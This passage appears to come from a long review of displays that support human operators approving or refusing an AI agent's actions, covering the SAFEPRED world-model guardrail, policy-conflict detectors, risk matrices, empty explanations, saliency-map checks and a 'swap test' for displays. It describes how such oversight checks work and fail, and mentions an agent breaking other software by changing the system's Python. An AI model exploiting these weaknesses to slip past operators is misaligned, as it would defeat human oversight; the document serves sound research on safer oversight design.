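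The figures are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiment. It describes the choices a designer faces. A simulation that looks further ahead may reveal more serious consequences but is less reliable. Showing more alternatives makes comparison possible but takes more effort to read, and finer detail takes longer to compute.

Some consequences of an action can be predicted with little guesswork. For example, software could delete the customer records from a copy of the database and list what disappears. But the copy can't show whether an auditor will ask for one of the deleted invoices in March. For questions like that, researchers use a world model, which predicts the state that will follow an action. It is often an AI language model that describes the next state in words.

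*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is guardrail software that uses a world model to check an agent's actions before they run. The paper gives the example of an agent that gets one project running by changing the computer's main version of Python, which breaks other programs that need the old version. The guardrail handles each proposed action in four steps.

1. The world model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules.
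2. It describes the immediate result, then the likely effect on the whole task, such as an obstacle that nobody could reverse.
3. It lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose something else.

In a test of 100 computer tasks, the agent followed the safety rules in 87% of tasks without a guardrail and 99% with this one. It completed 22% of tasks without the guardrail and 35% with it. The evidence on delayed harm is more limited. On the 44 tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93% to 100%, a difference of three tasks. With a general instruction to be safe, the agent also complied on all 44 tasks but completed only one.

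These predictions go to the agent, and no human operator took part. Like the combined score in *AURA*, the risk score is not a probability, so an operator could not compare it with a decision threshold.

One way to estimate the probability of harm is to run a simulation many times and count the harmful outcomes. If eight of 100 runs end in harm, the projected risk is 8%. More runs would narrow the uncertainty band but not correct errors in the simulator.

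### Why errors grow over several steps

A world model usually simulates several steps ahead by predicting one step at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that small errors therefore carry into later predictions and accumulate. If each step had a 95% chance of being right and the model never recovered from a mistake, a 10-step simulation would be entirely right about 60% of the time and a 20-step one about 36% of the time.

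How fast this happens depends on the setting. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models that predict what happens in text-based environments. In three well-structured environments, a specially trained model scored between 91% and 96% on a measure of whether plans made in the simulation still worked in the real environment. In more open-ended settings, the simulations tended to drift, although real observations along the way reduced the error.

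Ordinary computer use is closer to the open-ended kind. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improved a world model for computer tasks by retrieving tutorials for it. Even then, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), its simulations were useful for only about three steps on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. For this reason, *SAFEPRED* avoids long simulations and uses a general description of the long-term effect instead. This prevents errors from accumulating across steps, but the description can still be wrong.

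Simulations can also be too optimistic. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used the board game Diplomacy, in which the result of a move depends on what the other players do. When the language model simulated plans without the other players' moves, it predicted more success than the plans had in the real game. When the agent chose the best of several simulated moves, the predicted gain grew with the number of moves it considered, but the real gain did not.

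Choosing the best-looking option produces this effect even if the individual predictions are unbiased. Suppose an agent simulates ten clean-up plans that each have a true risk of 5%, and the estimates are scattered evenly between 1% and 9%. The lowest of the ten will be about 1.7% on average. An operator with a threshold of 2% would approve that plan, when they should refuse it because its true risk is 5%. A screen that shows only the agent's favourite plan should therefore base its risk figure on a simulation that the agent didn't use to choose the plan.

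### Whether simulated futures help operators

No user study appears to show that operators make better decisions when they see a simulation of several future steps. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest, but its screens showed the effect of only one pending action, based on recorded facts.

In *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested generated pictures of later consequences with 24 people who were carrying out tasks themselves. In digital painting, for instance, a preview could show why drawing the sun on the same layer as the background would make it hard to move later. People who saw these previews completed the painting task without a recorded error more often than people with ordinary step-by-step guidance, and did better on a quiz afterwards than people who saw generated videos of each step. The researchers found these benefits only in painting, not in a game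 or in mixing cocktails, and call the analysis exploratory. Some participants matched their work to the picture without understanding what it meant for later steps.

An operator could do the same with a simulated clean-up, approving the agent's next step because it looks like the preview, without considering whether the preview is right. A useful experiment would therefore include some incorrect simulations and count how often operators approve the action anyway.

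## Tests of tools that find and display policy conflicts

A simulation can show which records a deletion would destroy, but not whether the company's rules allow it. In the customer-database example, an amber mark showed the operator that two rules conflicted. Several tools now find such conflicts automatically, and researchers have compared some of their results with known answers. There is much less evidence on whether people who see the marks make better decisions.

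### What a red mark can mean

The tools described here deal with rules and people, whereas a conflict indicator in an aircraft can show that instruments disagree. In these tools, a red mark beside a proposed deletion could have three meanings.

| What the mark means | Example | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The action breaks a rule | The batch includes customers who bought something last year, but the company allows deletion only after six years | Refuse, or have the agent correct the batch |
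| Two rules that both apply disagree | The erasure rule requires the company to delete 1,200 invoices that the retention rule requires it to keep | Find out which rule takes priority, and restrict the use of the data in the meantime |
| The people affected disagree about the risk | The rules allow the deletion, but the finance manager worries about an audit and the privacy officer worries about a data leak | Ask the person responsible for weighing the two risks |

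Refusing the action is enough if the batch contains the wrong customers, but it does not settle a conflict between the retention and erasure rules, because keeping the invoices may break the erasure rule. If two managers disagree about an action that the rules allow, searching the rules will not settle the disagreement. An operator who sees only a red mark has to work out which situation applies before they can respond sensibly.

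### Finding conflicts in formal rules

Access-control systems, which decide who may open or change a file, store their rules in a form that a program can compare. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes each rule by the people and files it covers, the action, and whether it allows or denies that action. Two rules conflict if they cover some of the same people, files and actions, but one allows the action and the other denies it.

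In the customer database, one rule could forbid the agent to delete invoices less than ten years old, and another could allow it to delete the records of anyone who has bought nothing for six years. If the formal rules are correct, a program can list every record that both rules cover. The difficult part is translating the written rules into formal ones. Someone has to turn "personal data the company no longer needs" into a condition the database can test, such as "no purchases for six years", and the program cannot check whether that is what the erasure rule means.

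The system also needs a precedence rule to choose between conflicting decisions. Reeder and colleagues list several such rules, which can lead to different results for the same invoices.

| Precedence rule | What happens to the invoices |
|---|---|
| A rule that denies wins | The agent cannot delete them |
| The more specific rule wins | The agent cannot delete them, because the rule about invoices covers less than the rule about whole records |
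| The rule higher in the list wins, as in most firewalls | It depends on the order of the list |
| The newer rule wins | The agent deletes them if the company wrote the rule allowing deletion last |

The system always reaches a decision this way, so an operator may never learn that the rules disagreed. Some rule languages are also hard to check. *A Logic-Based Framework for Web Access Control Policies* notes that XACML, a popular language for access rules, lacked automated ways to detect errors before the rules took effect.

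### Finding conflicts in written policies

Most organisations write their rules as ordinary text. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a tool that a US police department is trying out. The software divides the department's roughly 84 policy documents into nearly 20,000 sections, which makes about 195 million possible pairs. Language models label pairs as conflicting, redundant, similar or different. In one conflict from the department's documents, one section required two hours of refresher training a year and another required four.

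Two sections conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. An order to notify a supervisor does not conflict with an order to notify the watch commander, because an officer can do both. A general rule also does not conflict with a clearly stated exception to it, so the amber mark on the customer records would be a mistake if the erasure rule ended with "unless the law requires the company to keep them".

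The cheaper of the tool's two search methods finds sections with similar content and has a model judge each pair. It checked almost the whole library in five minutes for $13. But rules can contradict each other without looking alike. Under one rule, narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, and under another, officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither was among the 20 sections most similar to the other.

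The more thorough search turns one document into a list of individual requirements. A cheap model compares the list with every section of another document, and a stronger model checks the possible matches. Comparing a document of 54 requirements with 885 sections took two and a half minutes and cost $1.60.

Baker and colleagues tested the tool on 302 pairs of sections, 26 of which conflicted. When given each pair directly, the thorough method identified 23 of the 26 conflicts but also flagged 34 pairs that did not conflict, a precision of 40.4% (23 of 57). When it had to search a whole document for the matching requirement, it found 16 of the 26 conflicts, a recall of 61.5%. The weaker model had dropped six of the ten missed conflicts, and the stronger model had mislabelled the other four. The less thorough search had an estimated recall of between 42% and 46%.

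When Baker and colleagues replaced the model that makes the final check with Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, the share of conflicts it recognised in given pairs fell from 88.5% to 42.3%. Opus may not be worse at the task in general, because they had tuned the instructions for the original model. But the result shows that an upgrade can make a conflict indicator worse, so the tool needs retesting after each one.

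### A hundred flags and a clean report

At a precision of 40.4%, about 40 of every 100 flags are real conflicts. But 9% of the test pairs were conflicts, a much higher share than in a real library. Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would drop to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer. If each flag took five minutes to check, a reviewer would then spend about 80 minutes for each real conflict found, compared with about 12 minutes at the precision in the test. Even 80 minutes may be less than it takes to find a conflict by reading the library.

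Recall does not depend on the base rate, so it is the better measure of what the tool misses. If a reviewer confirms eight conflicts, there were probably about 13 in total, so about five are still undiscovered.

Suppose a document has a 50% chance of containing one conflict and otherwise contains none. If the tool checks it and the reviewer finds no real conflict among the flags, there is still about a 28% chance that the document contains one. Finding none should therefore make the reviewer less worried, but it is far from proof that the rules agree.

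The developers tell reviewers that conflict flags have low precision by design, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false flag but never sees a missed conflict. They present the tool to departments as a complement to human review, not a certification, and warn against treating a report with no flags as evidence that the library has no conflicts. Each flag comes with a short reason and a quotation for each side of the conflict. The quotations also need checking, because a model supplies them, the software does not compare them with the originals, and one comes from the model's rewording of the requirement.

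The figures are also uncertain. The test included only 26 conflicts, so a 95% interval for the recall runs from about 43% to 78%. AI models assigned most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. Baker and colleagues improved the tool using the same 302 pairs on which they tested it, and they say this makes the recall optimistic. They have not yet reported how reviewers use the flags, so it is unclear whether the warnings about precision and recall change what reviewers do.

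### Showing who has access

The best evidence on how people use a conflict display comes from studies of file permissions, because researchers could score whether people reached the right result. An ordinary permissions screen lists the rules for one person or group at a time. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids* gives the example of a user called wesley, whose own rules seem to deny him permission to change a file, but who can change it because he belongs to a group that can.

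The Expandable Grid shows the combined result of all the rules. Files run down the side and people across the top. A green square means a person has access, a red one means they don't, and a yellow one means access is mixed within a group or folder. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports a 36-participant study in which people did far better with the grid than with the Windows XP screen. But the grid also used a different precedence rule, as Bauer notes in *Why Usability Can’t Be Just Skin Deep* (2009), so the improvement could have come from the display, the rule or both.

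The researchers separated the two in the 2009 study. They gave 54 students from technical subjects a set of tasks, six of which involved conflicting rules. In one, a teaching assistant called Jana needed access to a file but belonged to one group that had access and another that was denied it. Under the Windows precedence rule, the denial overrode the permission.

| Screen and precedence rule | Correct, all six tasks | Correct, Jana's task |
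|---|---|---|
| Grid, more specific rule wins | 70% | 89% |
| Grid, Windows precedence rule | 42% | 11% |
| Windows screen, Windows precedence rule | 33% | 44% |

Changing the precedence rule raised overall accuracy by 29 percentage points, compared with 8 for changing the display. In Jana's task, the grid with the Windows rule correctly showed red squares, but they stayed red when people clicked on them to allow access. Instead, people had to change the group's rule or remove Jana from the group, either of which could affect other people or files. The grid with the other precedence rule let them make an exception for Jana with a click.

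Letting the more specific rule win had a drawback in another task, where a ban on a group was supposed to override a member's existing permission. Only 50% of people got this right under that precedence rule, compared with 88% with the grid and the Windows rule. The mistake would leave the member with access they should have lost.

None of the students had worked as a system administrator, and they were setting permissions, not approving an agent's actions. The experimenter did not explain exactly how the precedence rules worked. The study therefore shows that people can deal with a conflict more easily if they can directly change the result, but not whether explaining the deciding rule would have helped.

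### Heat maps and maps of policies

The evidence from users of newer displays is mostly ratings and comments. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool for AI developers without legal training. The developer describes their system in a form, and a language model compares each part of the form with the articles of up to five laws. The model scores each pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation). A heat map shows these scores as colours, with the legal articles along one side and the parts of the form along the other. Pointing at a cell brings up the reason for its score.

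Three lawyers scored 324 of the same pairs, and PASTA's violation score was within one point of their median in 94% of cases. That figure makes PASTA look more accurate than it is, because most pairs involved little or no violation and PASTA tended to underrate the severe ones. Compared with the lawyers' judgment, the map may therefore understate severity most in the cells where violations are worst.

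Twelve practitioners tried the tool on their own systems. On average, they rated their ability to identify problems under particular laws at 4.7 and their ability to find ways to fix those problems at 3.9. Yang and colleagues do not report testing whether the practitioners found the right problems or made better decisions. One participant said they might delete a flagged item from their documentation, which would remove the flag without changing the AI system.

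PASTA's colours show possible violations, not conflicts between laws, because the model evaluates each law separately. Red cells under two laws don't show whether one change could satisfy both. The researchers leave detecting conflicts between laws to future work.

IBM's software compares policies with each other. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each policy lists what a chatbot's replies can and cannot contain. The conflict report puts the permitted content beside the forbidden content and labels such contradictions high severity. But two policies can contradict each other without applying to the same case. For example, the paper includes one alcohol policy for places where adults may drink and another for places where alcohol is banned. An operator would need to see where each policy applies before treating the contradiction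 as urgent.

The trials of IBM's format involved six people who revised 102 draft policies and three legal experts who wrote a new policy. Participants found the format intuitive. The team built the conflict finder after seeing how much time participants spent looking for conflicts by hand, so the trials did not test it. In the paper, the team reports no precision or recall for the finder and advises experts to verify its output.

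*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) deals with situations that no rule covers. Its map shows examples of an AI model's behaviour as dots, with similar texts close together. Other layers show topics and if-then rules, so a cluster of dots without a rule may indicate a gap. Distance on such a map would be a poor guide to conflicts, because contradictory rules can have little wording in common, as the two police rules about uniforms did.

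Twelve AI safety experts at Apple each used the map in a one-hour session. They wrote new rules for problems such as summaries that wrongly assumed someone's gender, then completed a survey and an interview. The sessions show that experts can use the map to find and fill gaps, but not that it would help them make better decisions about an agent's next action.

### Lines between people who disagree

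*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display for disagreements between people about the risks of an AI system. Each group affected by the system appears as a bubble, and lines connect the groups that disagree about a risk. Clicking on a bubble shows each side's reasons. The software highlights reasons that mention the same fact but support opposite conclusions. For example, one group may see no risk because a human reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite that review.

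For the deletion, such a display could show that the finance manager and the privacy officer are both concerned about the six-year limit. The finance manager thinks it is too short for an audit, and the privacy officer thinks it is too long to keep personal data. The operator would then know what to ask the person in charge.

However, a language model invented the groups in the study and judged the risks from each group's point of view. The groups disagreed about 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detection system, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for a medical diagnosis assistant. A risk counted as disputed if even one of eight or nine groups differed from the others. If nine groups each marked 5% of the risks at random, about 37% of the risks would count as disputed. The disagreement rates are therefore not evidence of how often real people disagree. Yadav and colleagues also report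 no user test of the display.

### Two clauses or a severity colour

If the screen shows only a red mark labelled "high severity", the operator cannot tell a real conflict from a false one. This is a serious problem with Policy Central, because most of its flags are wrong. The mark also does not show which records are affected or what would resolve the conflict.

Suppose the screen instead shows the retention clause, the erasure clause and the precedence rule that invoices stay if the law requires the company to keep them. It also shows that the conflict affects 1,200 of the 40,000 records. The operator can check that both clauses apply, remove those records from the batch and let the agent delete the other 38,800. If a clause has an exception that the software missed, the operator may notice it.

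None of these studies compared the two designs. The nearest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval screens. People approved fewer harmful requests, but took longer to decide, when they could see the user's instruction and what the agent had done. A colour may therefore be useful for sorting a long list of possible conflicts, as some of PASTA's users did, while the clauses are more useful for deciding what to do about one.

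Concrete cases could help when the clauses are hard to interpret. *Sketch-Based Access Control* (Monteiro and Das, 2026) describes software that turns a person's drawing of who should have access to what into formal rules. Some cards show conflicts and ambiguities, while others test the rules with short scenarios, such as a guest trying to use the front camera at 11 p.m. Each scenario card shows whether the current rules allow the request, deny it or are ambiguous. Fourteen people who used the software for access decisions from their own lives found gaps they had not anticipated. A similar card for the customer database could describe a seven-year-old invoice whose owner has asked for erasure.

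If no precedence rule exists, the screen should show that the conflict is unresolved, name the person who can resolve it, and include an option to send them the request. If the only options were Allow and Refuse, the operator would have to choose between the company's rules without the authority to do so.

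## Displays that look informative and are not

A severity colour can look as trustworthy as a calibrated probability even if nobody has compared it with outcomes. Decorative elements look like risk information but do not vary with the risk. Examples include a shield icon that stays green whatever the agent proposes and the constant 5% that made the imaginary operator worse off than having no display. Other elements do vary, but they rank actions in the wrong order or leave out information the operator needs.

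### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid of probability against severity, with a colour in each cell. Armies, health services and weather forecasters use these grids to sort risks. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the worse colour.

The grid below could sort an agent's proposed actions if the largest possible loss is 30,000.

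| Probability of harm | Loss below 10,000 | Loss of 10,000 to 20,000 | Loss above 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 67% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 33% to 67% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Below 33% | Green | Green | Green |

The display shows an action with a 34% chance of losing 11,000 in yellow and one with a 32% chance of losing 29,000 in green. Their expected losses are 3,740 and 9,280, so an operator who dealt with yellow actions first would start with the smaller risk.

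Changing the colours of a risk matrix would not solve the problem. A 10% chance of losing 30,000, a 20% chance of losing 15,000 and a 30% chance of losing 10,000 all have an expected loss of 3,000. Risks with equal expected loss form a curve on the chart, but the cells have straight edges, so some cells always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours.

This grid has the best colouring available, because it is the only colouring of a three-colour, three-by-three grid that meets all three of Cox's conditions. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains them. Red must always mean a larger risk than green. A gradual rise in probability and loss must not turn green directly into red. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends. The grid's red actions have expected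 losses of at least 13,400 and its green ones at most 10,000, but the expected losses of its yellow actions overlap with both.

This grid would not help with the customer database. An 8% chance of losing 10,000 falls in the bottom row, so it is green, although the expected loss of 800 is four times the cost of stopping. Moving the lowest boundary to 2% would help only with losses of about 10,000, because the probability at which stopping is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss. For a loss of 1,000, it is 20%.

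Risk matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that this pattern is normal, because organisations work hard to prevent the worst harms. They describe Cox's example, a two-by-two grid that labels a risk "low" if its probability and severity are both low, "high" if both are high and "medium" otherwise. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, values below 0.5 count as low, and the two always add up to 0.75. The size of a risk is its probability times its severity. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is labelled "low" and has a size of 0.14, while one with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 is labelled "medium" but has a size of only 0.09. Every "medium" risk in this example is smaller than every "low" one, so the grid ranks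 them less accurately than a coin toss would.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by placing 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in a matrix. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), as in Cox's example, but the matrix still separated low risks from medium ones correctly. Within the low category, the largest risk was 1,000 times the smallest. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the real ones. The test was limited because the real data included no high or very high risks.

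Matrices can also mislead because of how they divide up severity. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, imagine a forecast that gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain. If the matrix treats anything below 10% as unlikely, the forecaster issues no warning. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse leads to a yellow warning. Yet the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in the first forecast and 11% in the second. Taggart and Wilke propose overlapping categories, such as "moderate or worse", each defined in millimetres of rain and percentages. They also provide a score that lets a weather service check a matrix against what happened. Forecasters can expect to score best by reporting their real probabilities.

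### What risk matrices are good for

Defenders of risk matrices say the matrices start discussions and help people separate serious risks from trivial ones. Vatanpour and colleagues accept Cox's mathematics but would keep the matrix, provided that it informs decisions rather than driving them. That is reasonable for a meeting where people can question why a risk is in a particular cell, but it is a weaker defence of a coloured cell beside an Allow button, because the operator sees only the result. Even in meetings, according to an article from the information company Wolters Kluwer, time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent working out how accidents could happen and whether the safeguards are adequate.

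In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,699 members of the British public to compare invented flood risks in two preregistered experiments. Each step along the matrix axes stood for a fivefold increase in probability or impact. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly. People who read the same information in a short text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

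In the second experiment, the researchers changed the labels for the five levels from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4, even though the researchers had told every participant that each level was five times the one before. Most of this gain seems to have come from the numbers rather than the grid, since one group that read a text with the new labels scored 10.9, about as well as the groups with a matrix. Designers who keep a matrix should label it with real magnitudes.

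Colours can introduce a further bias. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, reports that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. People who were good with numbers were the most likely to do this. Suppose the potential loss is 15,000. In the grid above, reducing its risk from 34% to 32% turns the cell from yellow to green but prevents an expected loss of only 300. Reducing the risk from 66% to 34% prevents an expected loss of 4,800, yet the cell stays yellow.

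These experiments tested the public on made-up floods, so they don't show whether matrices help professionals manage real risks. Cox found little rigorous research on that question in 2008.

### A gauge that reads 73

Suppose a gauge beside the proposed deletion reads 73. The number looks more exact than an amber mark, but it comes with no unit, uncertainty band or record of past accuracy. The operator cannot tell whether 73 is a percentage, a rank among past actions or a point total.

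Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army grid whose scores look more informative than they are. The grid rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and prints a score such as 3.2 in each cell. Wall notes that nobody explains the weights. It is also unclear how the ratings combine, because Wall's formula multiplies them but the printed scores match a sum. The sum ranks an unlikely catastrophe (3.2) above a likely serious event (3.0), whereas multiplying would reverse that order and the weights would have no effect on it.

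The decimals are misleading because the ratings are only ranks. An "almost certain" event is rated 5 and an "almost never" event is rated 1, but the first is far more than five times as likely as the second. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with ranges of real values and probability distributions.

Before the 73 could guide a decision, the company would have to specify an event and a period, such as the loss of needed records within a year, and check how often that event followed similar scores. Suppose 12 of 400 past actions that scored between 70 and 75 destroyed needed records. The screen could then show a risk of 3%, with a 95% band from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the decision threshold is 2%, an operator who has to decide at once should refuse the deletion. But the band extends below the threshold, so a quick check might be worthwhile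 if there is time.

The company's record of past scores and outcomes would also show how many digits the gauge should display. Suppose actions that score 72 go wrong 3% of the time and actions that score 73 go wrong 4% of the time. The company would need about 5,300 past actions at each score to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies will have that many, so most gauges of this kind should show a range of scores or a few broad levels.

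Even a number with a good track record needs a decision threshold. Wall illustrates this with a simulation of what earthquakes might cost over 20 years. Someone who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss should consider the risk significant, but someone who sets the threshold above about 28 should not, although both see the same forecast. If a vendor colours a score of 73 amber without asking what the operator's company stands to lose, the colour reflects the vendor's guess at the company's threshold.

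### Explanations with no content

An explanation can also look informative without adding any information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if given a real reason (that the researcher was in a rush), and 93% if given the empty reason that the researcher had to make copies.

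In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether empty reasons also work when software gives them. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

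People who saw empty explanations gave similar trust ratings to people who saw real ones, and mostly higher ratings than people who saw none. Four of the ten people who saw empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten who saw real ones, but none of the ten who saw no explanation chose it.

With groups this small, chance would produce a gap of four against none about 9% of the time. One of the "empty" explanations also had some content, because it told people that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother. The study is therefore a reason to test for the effect, but weak evidence of its size.

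Another experiment, reported by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had the opposite result. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction, and fewer of them followed the AI than participants who received no explanation. Perhaps people reject an explanation more readily when they have their own opinion about the subject, as most people do about songs.

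Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing a real explanation with both an empty one and none at all. If operators trust an agent as much after reading "this deletion is safe because the agent checked it" as after reading a list of the checks, any trust the list adds over no explanation is not due to its contents. The comparison should also measure how accurate the operators' decisions are, since the students who solved visual puzzles became more confident after an explanation but not more accurate.

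### Heat maps of what a model looks at

For an AI model that recognises objects in photographs, a heat map highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly influenced the model's answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. The model could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its reasoning should have changed completely.

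When researchers randomised several layers of a model, maps from some methods changed, but maps from others, including guided backpropagation, hardly did. These maps still outlined the bird or dog in the image, much as a program that only detects edges would. They looked convincing because people expect a model to rely on the animal.

Randomisation is now a common check on explanation methods, but researchers disagree about how much it proves. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that a map of meaningless noise can score well because it changes whenever the model does. They also found that randomising from the output backwards preserves some of the activity in the earlier layers, so even a good map should change only partly. They concluded that researchers should not use the test to rank methods. Others have since proposed modified versions of it.

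In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models to a model with random weights. An automatic scoring system rated the resulting "concepts" about as interpretable as those from a trained model. A good interpretability score alone therefore doesn't show that a tool has found something the model learned.

### Do charts persuade people just by being charts?

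An unnecessary chart might make a claim look scientific and so raise trust, as an empty explanation can. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported such an effect in 2014. In one experiment, 61 people read that a new drug had reduced the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a two-bar chart of the same figures. Among those who saw the chart, 28 of 29 believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 21 of 31 among those who read only the text. A second experiment, with 56 students, also found greater belief among those who saw a chart.

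Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart had persuaded people through its association with science. They ruled out better understanding because people who had seen the chart were no better at recalling the drug's effect half an hour later. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, object that recalling a number tests memory, not understanding. They repeated the experiment four times, with 623 people in total, and added a comprehension question that asked how many of 20 people who would otherwise have caught a cold would still catch one with the drug.

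None of the four replications reproduced the original effect. In the first, 87% of people who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who did not see it. In the fourth, which used American volunteers as Tal and Wansink's first experiment did, the chart made people less convinced. Across all four, the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very likely reduced belief. Understanding improved most clearly in the first replication, where the text spelled out all the numbers in words and may have been hard to follow.

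Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the original ones. One possible reason is that their participants who saw only text believed in the drug more than Tal and Wansink's participants had, which left less room for a chart to persuade them. FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, lists no other attempts to repeat the study. For now, the larger experiments are the better evidence, and they give little reason to fear that a plain, accurate chart will mislead operators merely by being present.

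### The swap test

Anyone with access to a display and some past cases can test whether the display is informative by changing one thing at a time and recording what happens to the display and to people's decisions.

| What the tester changes | What should happen | A likely problem if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The real risk | The display changes | The element is decorative, or the software cannot detect this risk |
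| The display, by swapping it with that of another case | Operators' decisions change | Operators ignore the display or cannot read it |
| Only the colours or style | Operators' decisions stay the same | The design is influencing decisions |

A tester could make two copies of the customer database, one with 1,200 added invoices that the company must keep. If the agent proposes the same deletion in both, the display should show a higher projected risk for the copy with the invoices. A random number would also differ between the copies, so the tester needs to repeat this with many cases and check that the display usually shows more risk where there is more.

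Past losses can help test whether risk categories are informative. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* describes research that compared common categories of cyber risk with randomly assigned ones. Most of the common categories predicted the severity of future losses no better than the random ones did. The researcher Matteo Malavasi says the categories are still useful for explaining risks and planning responses. People defend risk matrices in a similar way.

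To test whether operators' decisions depend on the display, the tester shows them recorded actions, half with the display that belongs to the action and half with a display from another case. The two displays in a swap should be on opposite sides of the decision threshold, since otherwise even a perfect operator would make the same decision for both. Because swapped displays are false, the tester should run this test in a simulation where no real action depends on the answer, and explain the swap afterwards.

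Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts was in effect a swap test, and most of the testers failed to respond to the dangerous text.

Changing only a display's style can show whether its appearance affects operators' decisions. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) follows up the finding that people underestimated wildfire risk on maps that used transparency, and reports evidence that people take darker shading to mean more risk. If operators refuse more deletions when the same 3% risk appears in dark red instead of pale grey, some of their caution comes from the colour.

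The test needs a reasonable number of decisions, because with 50 independent decisions for each version, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points in approval rates. The tester should also record whether operators looked at anything besides the display. An operator who opens the database, sees that the swapped figure is wrong and sticks to the right decision produces the same result as one who never read the figure.

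## What records of deployed displays and accidents show

Swap tests are run in simulation, while deployed displays inform real decisions, sometimes by millions of people. But without a control group, it is hard to tell how much the display affected the outcome.

### How forecasters build the hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that starts at the storm and widens along its forecast path. According to the centre's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters place imaginary circles at eight points along the path, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and draw an outline around them. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the centre's forecast errors at that range over the past five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours to 200 nautical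 miles (370 km) at 120 hours.

The cone therefore shows the uncertainty in the position of the storm's centre, and about one centre in three should fall outside the circle for any given hour. It doesn't show how large the storm is or where it will do damage, and strong winds can reach far beyond the cone's edge.

Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) point out in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* that the circles are also the same size for every storm in the same ocean basin and season. A storm's cone is therefore no wider than the others even when forecasters are unusually unsure about that storm.

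### Hurricane Charley and the line to Tampa

As Hurricane Charley approached Florida's west coast in August 2004, the line down the middle of the forecast cone ran to Tampa Bay from early Thursday until late Friday morning. At 2 p.m. on Friday, forecasters moved the line about 100 miles south, and less than two hours later the storm hit Charlotte County with winds of 145 miles per hour. The county had been inside the cone for four days, but many residents had not left. Max Mayfield, then director of the National Hurricane Center, said the chance of a strike there had been 50% at 5 a.m. that day, a figure the cone did not show.

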